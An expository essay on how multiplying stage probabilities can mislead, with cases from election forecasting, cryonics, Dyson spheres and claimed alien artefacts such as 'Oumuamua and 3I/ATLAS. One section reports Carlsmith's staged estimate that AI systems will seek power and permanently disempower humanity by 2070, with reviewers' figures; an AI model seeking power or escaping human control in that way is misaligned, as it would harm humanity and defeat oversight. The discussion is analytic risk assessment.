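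Trump won the nomination, but that doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky has better evidence from partway through the race. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets put it at 74%. That figure requires probabilities of about 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which Yudkowsky points out would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had not seen the market.

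Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13% by early January, as Morris (2016) reported in Fortune. After Trump's victory, Silver published a long account of what had gone wrong. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes his conclusion that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. Silver also said he had not built a real statistical model, and the neuroscientist and election forecaster Sam Wang agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016).

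Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a problem that Silver could have noticed in 2015. Seventeen candidates were running for the Republican nomination, and each had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, do well early and collect delegates. If every candidate had a 50% chance at each of six stages, each would have less than a 2% chance of winning. The 17 chances would add up to only 27%, although one of the candidates was almost certain to win. Equal chances would have given each candidate about 6%, and Trump was leading in the polls.

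### Three ways to get too low an answer

**Forgetting to condition.** Each probability should suppose that the earlier stages have already gone well. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a candidate is weak and passes each stage with probability 0.45, and a 10% chance that the candidate is strong and passes each with probability 0.95. The average at every stage is 0.5, as in Silver's estimate. But the chance of passing all six is

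0.9 × 0.45⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶ = 0.081

or about 8% instead of 1.6%. Weak candidates seldom survive four stages, so a candidate who has survived them is probably strong. The chance of passing the last two is then 68%, not 25%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a forecaster could have doubted Trump in August and still expected him to win in March without any inconsistency.

Yudkowsky suspects that people who know this rule still don't follow it fully. Imagining that a candidate has won four times changes our picture of the race less than watching it happen would, because we don't ask what would have to be true for us to be so surprised.

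**Listing a stage that isn't needed, or missing another route.** A chain gives the probability that every link holds. If the outcome can also happen when a link fails, its probability is higher than the chain's. According to Arbital, Trump collected enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was not a separate hurdle. Yudkowsky thought this kind of mistake had mattered little in Silver's case.

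*Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that having several possible routes matters a great deal for inventions. Showing that a machine cannot fly like a bird does not show that people cannot fly, since balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all work. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme pursued several methods in parallel because only one had to succeed. The essay accepts that some problems do depend on a single step. For example, one way to produce human genomes with chosen traits is repeated selection among embryos, which needs a reliable way to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, whereas building a genome from scratch has several competing methods, so a setback to one would not stop it.

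**Avoiding high numbers.** People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. If ten stages each have a true conditional probability of 0.95, the event has a 60% chance, but a forecaster who won't go above 0.8 will get at most 11%. Yudkowsky adds that sceptics who want a low answer will be tempted to list more stages, and that warnings about overconfidence make people more reluctant to write 0.95.

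### The product rule is still true

The product rule is a theorem and holds for any number of claims, so a wrong answer must come from a wrong input or from using the answer for a broader claim than the chain describes. One reader of Yudkowsky's text complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the difference between estimating in stages and making these mistakes. Someone can dismiss an estimate for having many stages without saying which number is too low.

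Yudkowsky accused the programmer Jeff Kaufman of an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy for his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He considered other routes, such as reviving the body itself, but thought their chances were tiny. He admitted that his first version had so many entries for "other" causes of failure that together they came to 75%, a mistake he corrected in a later version.

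A commenter on Yudkowsky's text thought Kaufman had probably still not adjusted his estimates for the later steps enough, given that the earlier ones had succeeded. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that a customer would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later steps easier too. Adjusting some 30 probabilities for an explanation like that is very hard.

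Kaufman also gave an example of the method working. Businesses estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the share who pass each step, and he says this does much better than guessing the total. It works there because the businesses can count how many of the people who reach each step go on to pass it, so each share is already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has counted civilisations, so the example supports multiplying the steps together but gives no reason to trust invented inputs.

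### A staged estimate of catastrophe from AI

Yudkowsky named only two staged forecasts that he thought had gone wrong, Silver's and Kaufman's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is a better-documented case. It splits the claim that AI systems will take control from humanity by 2070 into six premises. Several reviewers gave their own numbers for these premises, as did superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in 2022 and 2023. The table gives the average for the nine reviewers who put a separate number on every premise, and the superforecasters' final median.

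| Premise (by 2070, given the premises above it) | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 62% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 67% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 58% | 25% |
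| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 53% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 84% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The nine reviewers' answers were positively correlated for 12 of the 15 pairs of premises. The strongest correlation was between the third premise and the fifth, at 0.91, or 0.86 without one reviewer who gave both almost no chance. Reviewers who expected safe AI to be hard to build also tended to expect a failure to be hard to contain.

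Averaging the nine reviewers' answers to each question and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. A forecaster who thinks the reviewers are equally likely to be right should use 11%, because if one pessimistic answer is correct, the others probably are too.

The correlation also suggests that some reviewers conditioned too little. When people who doubt the third premise are asked to suppose it is true, their outlook should move closer to that of the people who expected it. The reviewers' answers to the fifth premise should then have converged, but they ranged from 0.5% to 95%. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few reviewers, and two people can agree about how hard it is to build safe AI and still disagree, for good reasons, about how well governments would respond to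 an accident.

Direct estimates of the overall risk tended to be higher than the products of the stage probabilities. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave stage probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' median for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the stages, although a group's medians need not multiply consistently as one person's probabilities must. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called 5% much too low and arrived at more than 77% using three stages instead of six. He had other reasons for pessimism, so the number of stages may explain little of the difference.

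Carlsmith had anticipated most of these problems. He warned that people might fail to update on the earlier premises when estimating later ones, that each extra premise could lower the total, and that catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. He therefore treated the product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for other scenarios. As a check, he merged the six premises into three and got 65% × 35% × 20%, which is again about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to thinking about the original six. When he used low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

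In May 2022, Joe Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10%. Late in 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the probability of AI destroying humanity's future was in double digits. This later figure has no 2070 deadline and no list of premises, so we can't tell from it which of the original numbers was too low.

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith described a habit that resembles failing to condition. Many people become much more worried about AI each time a company releases a better system. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but people who expected it should have been worried already.

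### Experiments on compound events

Staged estimates can come out too low, but psychologists have found that judging the whole prediction at once produces the opposite error. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags. One bet paid out if a single draw succeeded, with a 50% chance. Another paid out only if seven draws in a row succeeded, each with a 90% chance, giving an overall chance of 0.9⁷, or 48%. Most people preferred the seven draws. They seem to have started from the 90% and not moved far enough down. This error is milder than the one in the Linda problem, since the two bets are separate events, but it also makes a combination of events seem too likely.

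People made the opposite mistake when at least one of seven draws had to succeed, each with a 10% chance. The probability is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, yet most preferred the single draw at 50%. People who judge a whole event directly therefore tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain happens, and underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways. When a step-by-step estimate is lower than someone's gut feeling, the reason may be that they overestimated the chain.

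Another experiment shows how easily people overlook routes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each would cause. With the full diagram, people put 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three branches, that figure should have risen to 47% to cover them, but it rose to only 14%.

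Listing possibilities can also push an estimate up. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. The higher figure was closer to the truth, but asking about each cause separately would have raised the total whatever the true figure was.

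There is less evidence on whether breaking a question into parts makes forecasts more accurate. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found that people estimated unfamiliar quantities better when they estimated the components first. Donald MacGregor reviewed such studies in 2001 and recommended splitting a question when the answer is very uncertain, but not when people can already estimate it well. These studies mostly concerned quantities, such as how much of a product people buy in a year, rather than the probability that a series of events will all happen.

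The nearest evidence on probabilities comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, treats the project as important evidence about how to predict well. A former participant who joined the argument over Yudkowsky's text recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time and that nobody thought this was inaccurate. This shows that very good forecasters can use the method, but not that the method made them good. Their questions also usually resolved within months, so they could learn from their mistakes, while forecasters of alien behaviour get no such feedback.

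Splitting a prediction into links helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole. This is true of the first link in the Dyson sphere chain, because astronomers can count stars and planets, but much less true of the later links.

### A hidden trait in the Dyson sphere chain

The calculation that gave 3.1% treated each of the last five links as an independent coin toss. Suppose instead that some trait affects all five, perhaps an ability to keep long projects going, which would help a civilisation survive, grow, build on a huge scale and maintain what it has built. Suppose also that half of civilisations have the trait, and that each link has a 90% chance of holding for them and a 10% chance for the rest.

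Each link, considered alone, still has a probability of one half. But the probability that a civilisation passes all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

or 29.5%, more than nine times the earlier figure. The product rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions properly:

| Link | Probability considered alone | Probability given the earlier links | Chance that a civilisation that has passed this link has the trait |
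|---|---|---|---|
| 2. It lasts | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Its energy use outgrows its planet | 50% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 4. It turns to starlight | 50% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5. It captures a noticeable amount | 50% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 6. The structure stands when we look | 50% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Product | 3.1% | 29.5% | |

By the third link, nearly every remaining civilisation has the trait. A forecaster who gives link 4 a 50% chance is estimating it for the average civilisation, but most civilisations have already failed an earlier link, so 50% is too low for those that remain.

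Nobody knows whether such a trait exists, and a difference between 90% and 10% would be a strong effect. If each link is instead 70% likely with the trait and 30% likely without it, all five hold with probability 8.5%, which is still nearly three times the original figure.

One link holding can also make another less likely to hold. Rapid growth in energy use might help a civilisation outgrow its planet but also make it more likely to ruin that planet and die out. Suppose half of civilisations are cautious, with a 90% chance of lasting and a 10% chance of outgrowing their planet, and the other half have the reverse odds. Each link again has an average chance of 50%, but both hold in only 9% of cases. Treating the links as independent would give 25%, which is too high. Before adjusting the answer, a forecaster therefore has to identify what connects the links and whether it makes them more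 or less likely to hold together.

### When all civilisations share the trait

The trait might differ from one civilisation to the next, or it might be a fact about the world that is the same for all of them. For example, machines that can build and repair collectors without supervision may be possible for everybody or for nobody. For any single civilisation, the chance of success is 29.5% in both cases. For a group, the results are very different:

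| Assumption about the last five links | One civilisation | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate links, no trait | 3.1% | 27% | 96% |
| Trait varies independently between civilisations | 29.5% | 97% | almost 100% |
| All civilisations have the trait or all lack it | 29.5% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, if the trait is present, each civilisation has a 59% chance of success, so a group of ten will almost certainly include a builder. If it is absent, each has a one in 100,000 chance, and even a group of 100 has only about a 0.1% chance of including one. The answer is therefore close to the probability that the trait is present, whether there are ten civilisations or 100.

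The answer rises if the links within each civilisation are correlated, but falls if the civilisations are correlated with one another. Compared with the first row, the shared trait raises the probability of a Dyson sphere if there are fewer than about 22 civilisations and lowers it if there are more. If the first link again has a probability of one half, and there are 100 civilisations whenever it holds, the overall probability falls from 48% to 25%. Raising every staged estimate to correct for the multiple-stage fallacy would therefore move this one in the wrong direction.

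### Other routes to a Dyson sphere

How far other routes raise an estimate depends on how often the outcome would come about without the chain. Whenever the whole chain holds, the outcome happens, so

P(outcome) = P(chain) / P(chain given outcome)

If the chain accounts for 80% of the cases in which the outcome occurs, the forecaster divides the estimate by 0.8, which raises it by a quarter. The estimate would be ten times too low only if the chain accounted for a tenth of the cases.

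Link 3 is the obvious one to test, because a civilisation might enclose its star without outgrowing its planet, perhaps to run enormous computers or as a monument. Suppose that a civilisation without a shortage is one fifth as likely to turn to starlight as one that has one, which makes the probability 10%. With the other links at one half, this second route has a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6%

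The total rises from 3.1% to about 3.8%, and the original chain accounts for 83% of the cases. This correction is much smaller than the one for a hidden trait. Most of the other links can't be bypassed. For example, somebody has to have built the Dyson sphere, and it has to be standing when we look.

The argument in *Technology Forecasting* is weaker for enclosing a star than for aircraft. It assumes that people want a result and keep trying methods until one works. Many people wanted to fly, but we have no evidence that any civilisation wants to enclose its star. If a civilisation wants energy, the many ways to get it make enclosing its star less likely. The argument does support the broader forecast that somebody in the Galaxy uses energy on a detectable scale, which doesn't depend on link 4 of the chain.

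Counting the different routes to an outcome can also make the answer too high. Suppose someone lists 20 ways in which aliens might have left a visible sign and gives each a 5% chance. Adding them gives 100%, which is correct only if no two can happen together. If the 20 are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 5% may also be far too high, since people are as reluctant to write 0.1% as 99%. At 0.1% each, the chance of at least one is about 2%.

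The routes are unlikely to be independent either, because all of them need another civilisation to exist. If that first link has a probability of one half, the total cannot exceed one half, however many signs we list that alien civilisations might leave in the Galaxy. An argument that there are "so many ways" for something to happen needs as much scrutiny as an argument that so many things have to go right, and it is harder to check because people who make it seldom write down the numbers.

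### A checklist

Signs that a staged estimate is too low:

1. **The later probabilities are the same as they would be alone.** Describe the kind of civilisation that would pass the first few links, then estimate the next link for that kind only.
2. **The outcome could still happen if a link failed.** Remove the link, or estimate the other route and add it. Then ask how often the outcome, if it happened, would have come through the chain.
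3. **A long list contains no probability above 0.9.** Look for links that almost always hold once the earlier ones do, and ask whether caution alone kept their numbers down.
4. **The answer changes with the number of links.** Merge the chain into two or three larger claims and estimate those afresh, preferably before looking at the old product. Splitting a link of one half into two equal parts should give about 0.71 for each, not one half again.
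5. **The rival outcomes don't add up to 1.** Use the same method for every alternative. For link 4, that means estimating the chances that a civilisation turns to fusion, to some other source or to none, as well as to starlight.

Signs that it is too high:

1. **The chain leaves out something that must be true.** Tell the story of how the outcome would fail after every listed link had held. If the story is plausible, it points to a missing link.
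2. **Two links pull against each other**, as growth and survival may do.
3. **The estimate treats civilisations as independent when one fact would stop them all.** Work out the answer for each possible state of that fact and average the results.
4. **The total comes from a long list of alternative routes.** Find the condition that all of them share, and cap the total at its probability.

If the product still differs from a direct judgement of the whole, the forecaster can look for the link that causes the gap. A forecaster who thinks 3.1% is too low should be able to say which link has a probability above one half, and what about the earlier links makes it so.

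## Judging a claim that an observed object is alien technology

Multiplying small probabilities can make a prediction about aliens look hopeless, but it can also make alien technology look like the only explanation for a strange object. Someone can list the object's odd features, estimate how rarely nature produces each one, and multiply the estimates. After a few features, a natural explanation looks impossible. Avi Loeb argued this way about 'Oumuamua.

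### A one-in-a-trillion comet

The Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii found 'Oumuamua in October 2017. Its path showed that it came from outside the Solar System, so astronomers expected it to be a comet or asteroid that another planetary system had thrown out. In *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cowie describes three ways in which it didn't fit:

- **Number.** Pan-STARRS had searched so little that finding one object so soon implied that they were far more common than models had predicted.
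- **Shape.** The object's brightness varied so much that it must have been either a long cigar, perhaps six times as long as it was wide, or a flat pancake.
- **Acceleration.** Something besides gravity pushed it away from the Sun, with a force of about 1/1,200 of the Sun's pull. Escaping gas pushes comets in this way, but nobody saw a tail, and the Spitzer Space Telescope found none of the carbon-bearing gases that comets usually give off.

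The extra push weakened with the square of the distance from the Sun, just as sunlight does. In 2018 Shmuel Bialy and Loeb proposed that sunlight was pushing the object, and that it was less than about a millimetre thick and possibly an alien light sail.

In a 2021 book, Loeb estimated how rare a comet like this would be. He put the odds of its shape, rotation and brightness at one in a million. He thought perhaps one comet in a thousand would keep a steady spin while losing gas, and one in a thousand would accelerate so smoothly. Multiplying these gives one in a trillion.

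The last two factors are probably not independent. If gas seeps evenly from the whole surface instead of bursting out in jets, the comet will keep a steady spin and accelerate smoothly. If one comet in a thousand behaves like this, the two features together lower the probability by a factor of a thousand, not a million, and the product becomes one in a billion. Treating the features as independent repeats the mistake of forgetting to condition, this time making the natural explanation look less likely than it is.

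A sail would have had to keep facing the Sun to accelerate so smoothly, but 'Oumuamua was tumbling. A thin sheet would also almost vanish whenever it turned edge-on. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the sail model fits the observed brightness badly, mainly because 'Oumuamua never faded to nothing during its cycle of about eight hours.

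### Natural explanations

Astronomers have proposed several natural objects that would accelerate without a visible tail.

| Proposal | Source of the push | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Comet poor in carbon (2019) | Water vapour, which the observations could have missed | It needs about a tenth of the carbon dioxide seen in known comets |
| Very porous clump of icy dust (2019) | Sunlight, because the clump is so light | Nobody has seen such a large, fragile clump |
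| Hydrogen ice (2020) | Hydrogen gas, which the telescopes could not detect | The ice might evaporate before it arrived |
| Nitrogen ice chipped off a Pluto-like world (2021) | Nitrogen gas, which is also hard to detect | Other systems would have to eject a great deal of it |
| Water ice that cosmic rays have altered (2023) | Hydrogen trapped in the ice, which escapes as the ice warms | The surface may have been too cold |

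Each natural explanation proposed for 'Oumuamua was tailored to the observations, as was Loeb's light sail. None of the natural explanations has won general agreement, but a critic of Loeb doesn't need to know which is right, because the probability that the object was natural is the sum of the probabilities of all the natural explanations.

Astronomers have also started to find dark comets, objects in our own Solar System that accelerate like comets but show no tail. Davenport and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows the boundary between natural and suspicious accelerations.

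### The missing prior

Cowie thinks many of Loeb's critics answered the wrong question. A team of specialists concluded in 2019 that a natural object could account for everything about 'Oumuamua, while listing its shape, rotation and origin as open questions. Loeb could accept that a natural explanation was possible, because he had only called it very improbable.

Cowie instead divides Loeb's argument into a negative claim and a positive one. The negative claim is that natural explanations do badly. The positive claim has two parts:

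1. If 'Oumuamua were an alien artefact, we could explain its behaviour quite well.
2. There is a fair chance of meeting such an artefact in the Solar System.

Loeb spent most of his effort on the first part, which is a conditional claim. Cowie uses an example to show why this is not enough. He comes home and hears church music, which his grandfather used to play. His grandfather's presence would explain the music very well, but his grandfather is dead. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood is high but the prior is practically zero.

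In *The 'Oumuamua Controversy*, Cowie tests which part of Loeb's case matters more by imagining that 'Oumuamua's extra push had fallen with the cube of its distance from the Sun. That would have ruled out a sail, but it would not have hurt the claim that 'Oumuamua was an artefact, since the push would have been even harder to explain naturally. The case therefore rests mostly on Loeb's optimism about how many artefacts there are to find.

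Loeb appealed to Sherlock Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true. But he had only called the natural explanations improbable, not ruled them out, and alien technology may be even less probable.

Cowie then argues that the artefact hypothesis can compete only if we can be confident that there are many technological civilisations, and we can't be, because estimates of their number vary so widely. An opponent might reply that this ignorance also prevents us from calling the artefact a worse explanation than a comet. Cowie answers that having very little idea how good an explanation is doesn't make it an even bet.

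I think he is right about that, but his argument requires more confidence than Loeb needs. If the natural explanation had a probability of one in a trillion, an artefact with a prior of one in a billion would be far more probable. To answer Loeb, a critic also has to challenge the negative claim.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Loeb mainly compared the artefact explanation with familiar comets and asteroids. Cowie points out that the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of yet, an "unconceived alternative". This possibility deserves more weight when people understand the subject less well. Engineers know roughly what makes bridges collapse, so a completely new cause would be surprising. Astronomers had never seen an object from another planetary system before 2017, and had rarely studied any object as small as 'Oumuamua.

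The astronomer Karen Meech gave Cowie the example of Pan, a small moon of Saturn. When spacecraft first showed its flattened shape, nobody had a theory of how it could have formed. Researchers later reproduced the shape in simulations.

Cowie raises an objection to his own argument. If critics can always appeal to a natural explanation that nobody has thought of, it seems that no evidence could ever prove them wrong. He accepts that critics have this freedom to some degree, but thinks it is justified because scientists have repeatedly found natural explanations for things that once looked like signs of life. In 2015, for example, irregular dips in the light of the star KIC 8462852 led to suggestions of a Dyson sphere under construction. Later observations showed that the star dimmed more in blue light than in red, which fine dust would cause but solid collectors would not.

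An invented example shows how much an unknown explanation can matter, and where the cheque runs out.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the observations | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of comet | 0.99 | 10⁻¹² | 9.9 × 10⁻¹³ | About 1 in 10 million |
| Unfamiliar natural body | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 99.999% |
| Alien artefact | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

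The odds favour an artefact over the known type of comet by about 100 to 1. If those were the only two possibilities, we should be 99% sure that the object is alien technology. Adding a third possibility, an unfamiliar natural body with a prior probability of only 1%, cuts the probability of an artefact to about 1 in 100,000. An observer could therefore correctly rule out every known type of comet and still have almost no reason to believe that the object is alien technology.

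Suppose the object does something that an unfamiliar natural body is as unlikely to do as a comet, such as answering a radio message. If the probability of an unfamiliar natural body doing this also falls to 10⁻¹², and the other numbers stay the same, the posterior probability that the object is an artefact rises to 99%. So appealing to unknown explanations can fail. Cowie adds that there is less room for such explanations as astronomers learn more about small bodies, and that finding life on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth might raise the prior for artefacts.

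The weak point of the calculation is that nobody can measure the likelihood of the observations under an explanation that nobody has thought of. The prior probability that the object is an artefact is no easier to estimate. In the example, a prior of about 1 in 10,000 would make the artefact as probable as not. An optimist can exceed that without being sure that artefacts are common. A 1% chance that one interstellar object in ten is artificial gives an average prior of 1 in 1,000, which raises the artefact's posterior to about 91%.

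If 'Oumuamua belonged to a population of objects on random paths, finding it so soon implied roughly 10¹⁵ of them for every star. If a tenth were artefacts, as the optimist assumes, civilisations would have had to launch about 100 trillion per star. They could have launched far fewer if they aimed them at planets like ours, but that adds a claim about their motives.

The likelihood of 0.1 is also generous. It suits a thin sail, but an artefact need not be a sail, an issue Ćirković raised about 'Oumuamua. A forecaster can give "a thin sail" a high likelihood and a low prior, or "an artefact" a higher prior and a low likelihood, but it is a mistake to combine the higher prior with the high likelihood.

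### The case of 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025 the ATLAS survey found 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object. Within weeks, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine points in favour of its being alien technology. They called the paper largely a "pedagogical exercise" and said they did not necessarily believe the hypothesis. Loeb kept revising the list. In the autumn, according to Freethought Blogs' *The illogical logic of Avi Loeb and the 3I/ATLAS clown show* (2025), it included the direction of the "Wow! signal", an unexplained burst of radio waves from 1977.

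These are the main features to which Loeb or his colleagues attached numbers:

| Feature | Their probability |
|---|---|
| Its path lies within 5° of Earth's orbital plane, in the opposite direction to the planets | 0.2% |
| It passes unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter | 0.005% |
| The Sun hides it from Earth when it is closest to the Sun | 7% |
| It arrived from within 9° of the direction of the "Wow! signal" | 0.6% |

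Multiplying the four gives about one in 24 billion.

They also argued that 3I/ATLAS was too big. If it was a bare asteroid, it had to be about 20 kilometres across, and objects that large should be extremely rare. But a comet looks bigger than it is because a cloud of gas and dust surrounds it. National Geographic reported that the solid part was probably no more than 5.6 kilometres long and might be as small as 440 metres.

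Futurism reported that in October Loeb put the chance that 3I/ATLAS "does not have a fully natural origin" at 30 to 40%. Reaching 35% from a prior of one in a billion would take evidence about 540 million times more probable for an artefact than for a natural object, or about 540,000 times if the prior were one in a million. Loeb's figure therefore requires either a high prior or very strong evidence from the object's anomalies.

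The astronomer Jason Wright, who wrote the review of Dyson spheres, answered the list point by point in November. In IBTimes UK's (2025) summary, he considered the anomalies "statistical quirks" and ordinary cometary behaviour. One of them was a tail that pointed towards the Sun. IFLScience noted his reply that astronomers had seen such tails since at least 1974, when Comet Kohoutek had one. *The Tail of Comet ATLAS is Backwards* (2025), by a team led by David Jewitt, attributes the tail to ice evaporating almost entirely on the side facing the Sun and carrying off dust grains too large for sunlight to push back into an ordinary tail.

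The tail also shows how a list of anomalies can grow whatever astronomers observe. Felton reports in *Avi Loeb Says Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Is "Most Likely Natural"* that Loeb called the lack of a tail anomalous in August. When the comet developed a tail, and another pointing towards the Sun, he listed those too. *What Happened to Comet 3I/Atlas* (2026) similarly criticises Loeb for finding it suspicious that 'Oumuamua came close to Earth, and then that 3I/ATLAS did not. An observation can't be much evidence for aliens if the opposite observation would also have counted in their favour.

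Radio astronomers ran a more informative test, because they could say in advance what an artificial signal should look like. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues, December 2025) reports 7.25 hours of observations made in July with the Allen Telescope Array in California. The telescope picked up nearly 74 million narrow-band signals, almost all of them human interference. The team discarded crowded frequency bands, then kept only signals whose frequency drifted at a rate that matched the object's known motion. They also compared the beam aimed at 3I/ATLAS with one aimed beside it, since a signal from the object should be much stronger in the first. They inspected the remaining 211 signals by eye and found that all were interference. The search would have detected a transmitter of 10 to 110 watts, depending on the frequency.

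*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports another search, made with a 100-metre dish on 18 December, a day before the comet's closest approach to Earth. The telescope alternated between pointing at the comet and away from it. Of 471,198 signals, nine passed the automatic filter, and these also turned out to be interference. The search ruled out a steady transmitter sending more than 0.1 watts in all directions at the frequencies covered, which is about a tenth of a mobile phone's output.

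This result almost rules out such a transmitter, but it is weak evidence against a silent craft. If an alien craft had a 10% chance of transmitting detectably during the search, detecting no signal would lower a 35% probability that the object is an alien craft only to about 33%.

Hibberd and colleagues had predicted more specifically that a probe or weapon from 3I/ATLAS would best reach its target planet between 21 November and 5 December 2025. None arrived. Felton reports that after the closest approach, Loeb agreed that the object was "most likely natural", because it had not manoeuvred or done anything unusual.

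That phrase is compatible with his earlier estimate of a 30 to 40% chance of an unnatural origin, which already made a natural one more likely. IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* describes a later list of 18 anomalies, with the object still at 4 on Loeb's scale from 0 (natural) to 10 (definitely technological). Refuting a 35% forecast takes a series of natural comets, not just one. If Loeb gave each of ten objects a 35% chance of an unnatural origin and all ten were natural, the probability of that outcome under his forecasts would be only 1.3%.

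### Features chosen after the observation

An interstellar object has a speed, direction, tilt, size, colour, rotation period and chemical composition. It passes each of eight planets at some distance, and it comes from somewhere near one famous star or another. Any of these could turn out to be odd. If 50 independent features each have a 1 in 100 chance of looking odd, the chance that at least one does is

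1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

An ordinary comet will therefore show a one-in-100 oddity about 40% of the time. Anyone who finds three such oddities and multiplies them gets one in a million, but the true chance of finding three depends on how many features there were to look through:

| Features examined | At least one oddity | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
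| 200 | 87% | 60% | 32% |

The planetary encounters of 3I/ATLAS show how much this can change a probability. Hibberd and colleagues kept the comet's orbit fixed and assumed it could have arrived at any time. They then calculated the chance that each planet would be at least as close to the comet, measured by angle around the Sun, as it really was. The chances were 5.53% for Venus, 3.97% for Mars and 2.20% for Jupiter, which multiply to 0.005%.

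But a product of three such numbers is usually small. Different arrival times would have produced other combinations just as impressive, such as a closer pass by Mars and a more distant one by Venus. If x is the product and L is the natural logarithm of 1/x, the chance of getting a product at least as small is

x × (1 + L + L²/2)

which is 0.3% here, about 60 times higher. Nobody had chosen Venus, Mars and Jupiter beforehand, either. If any three of the eight planets would have done, the figure rises to about 4%. Venus was never especially close, since the comet's nearest approach to it was 0.65 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

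The probability given for the orbit's tilt needs a similar correction. The 0.2% covers only paths that run opposite to the planets' motion. A path within 5° in the same direction would have looked just as remarkable, so the figure should be at least 0.4%.

A second problem, even if every probability is right, is that a list of anomalies leaves out most of the evidence for a comet. An oddity supports an artefact only if artefacts are more likely than comets to have it, and features that look normal are evidence too. Suppose that each of 50 independent features has a 1% chance of looking odd on a comet and a 20% chance on an artefact. Three odd features favour the artefact by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. The 47 normal ones favour the comet by (0.99/0.80)⁴⁷, or about 22,000 to 1. Together, the 50 features favour the comet by nearly 3 to 1.

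Astronomers should still take some surprises seriously. Before 2017, they already measured the accelerations of comets and had physical reasons to expect visible gas when a comet accelerates, so 'Oumuamua's acceleration without visible gas was a real puzzle. Nobody had a reason to check beforehand whether 3I/ATLAS would be close to the direction of the "Wow! signal", so its closeness was not a puzzle.

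### Deciding in advance what to look for

The remedy is to fix the criteria before the next object arrives. Davenport and colleagues recommend looking for four kinds of sign:

- **Unusual motion**, such as a sudden acceleration with no increase in escaping gas, or several objects arriving from the same direction at about the same time. In 2001 a supposed asteroid changed course while radar was tracking it, and turned out to be NASA's WIND spacecraft.
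- **Unusual colour or spectrum**, including waste heat before the Sun has warmed the object. An object lit by its own lamps would also fade differently as it moved away from the Sun. Reflected sunlight falls with the fourth power of distance, because it weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while lamplight falls with the square.
- **Unusual shape**, which astronomers can usually infer only from changes in brightness.
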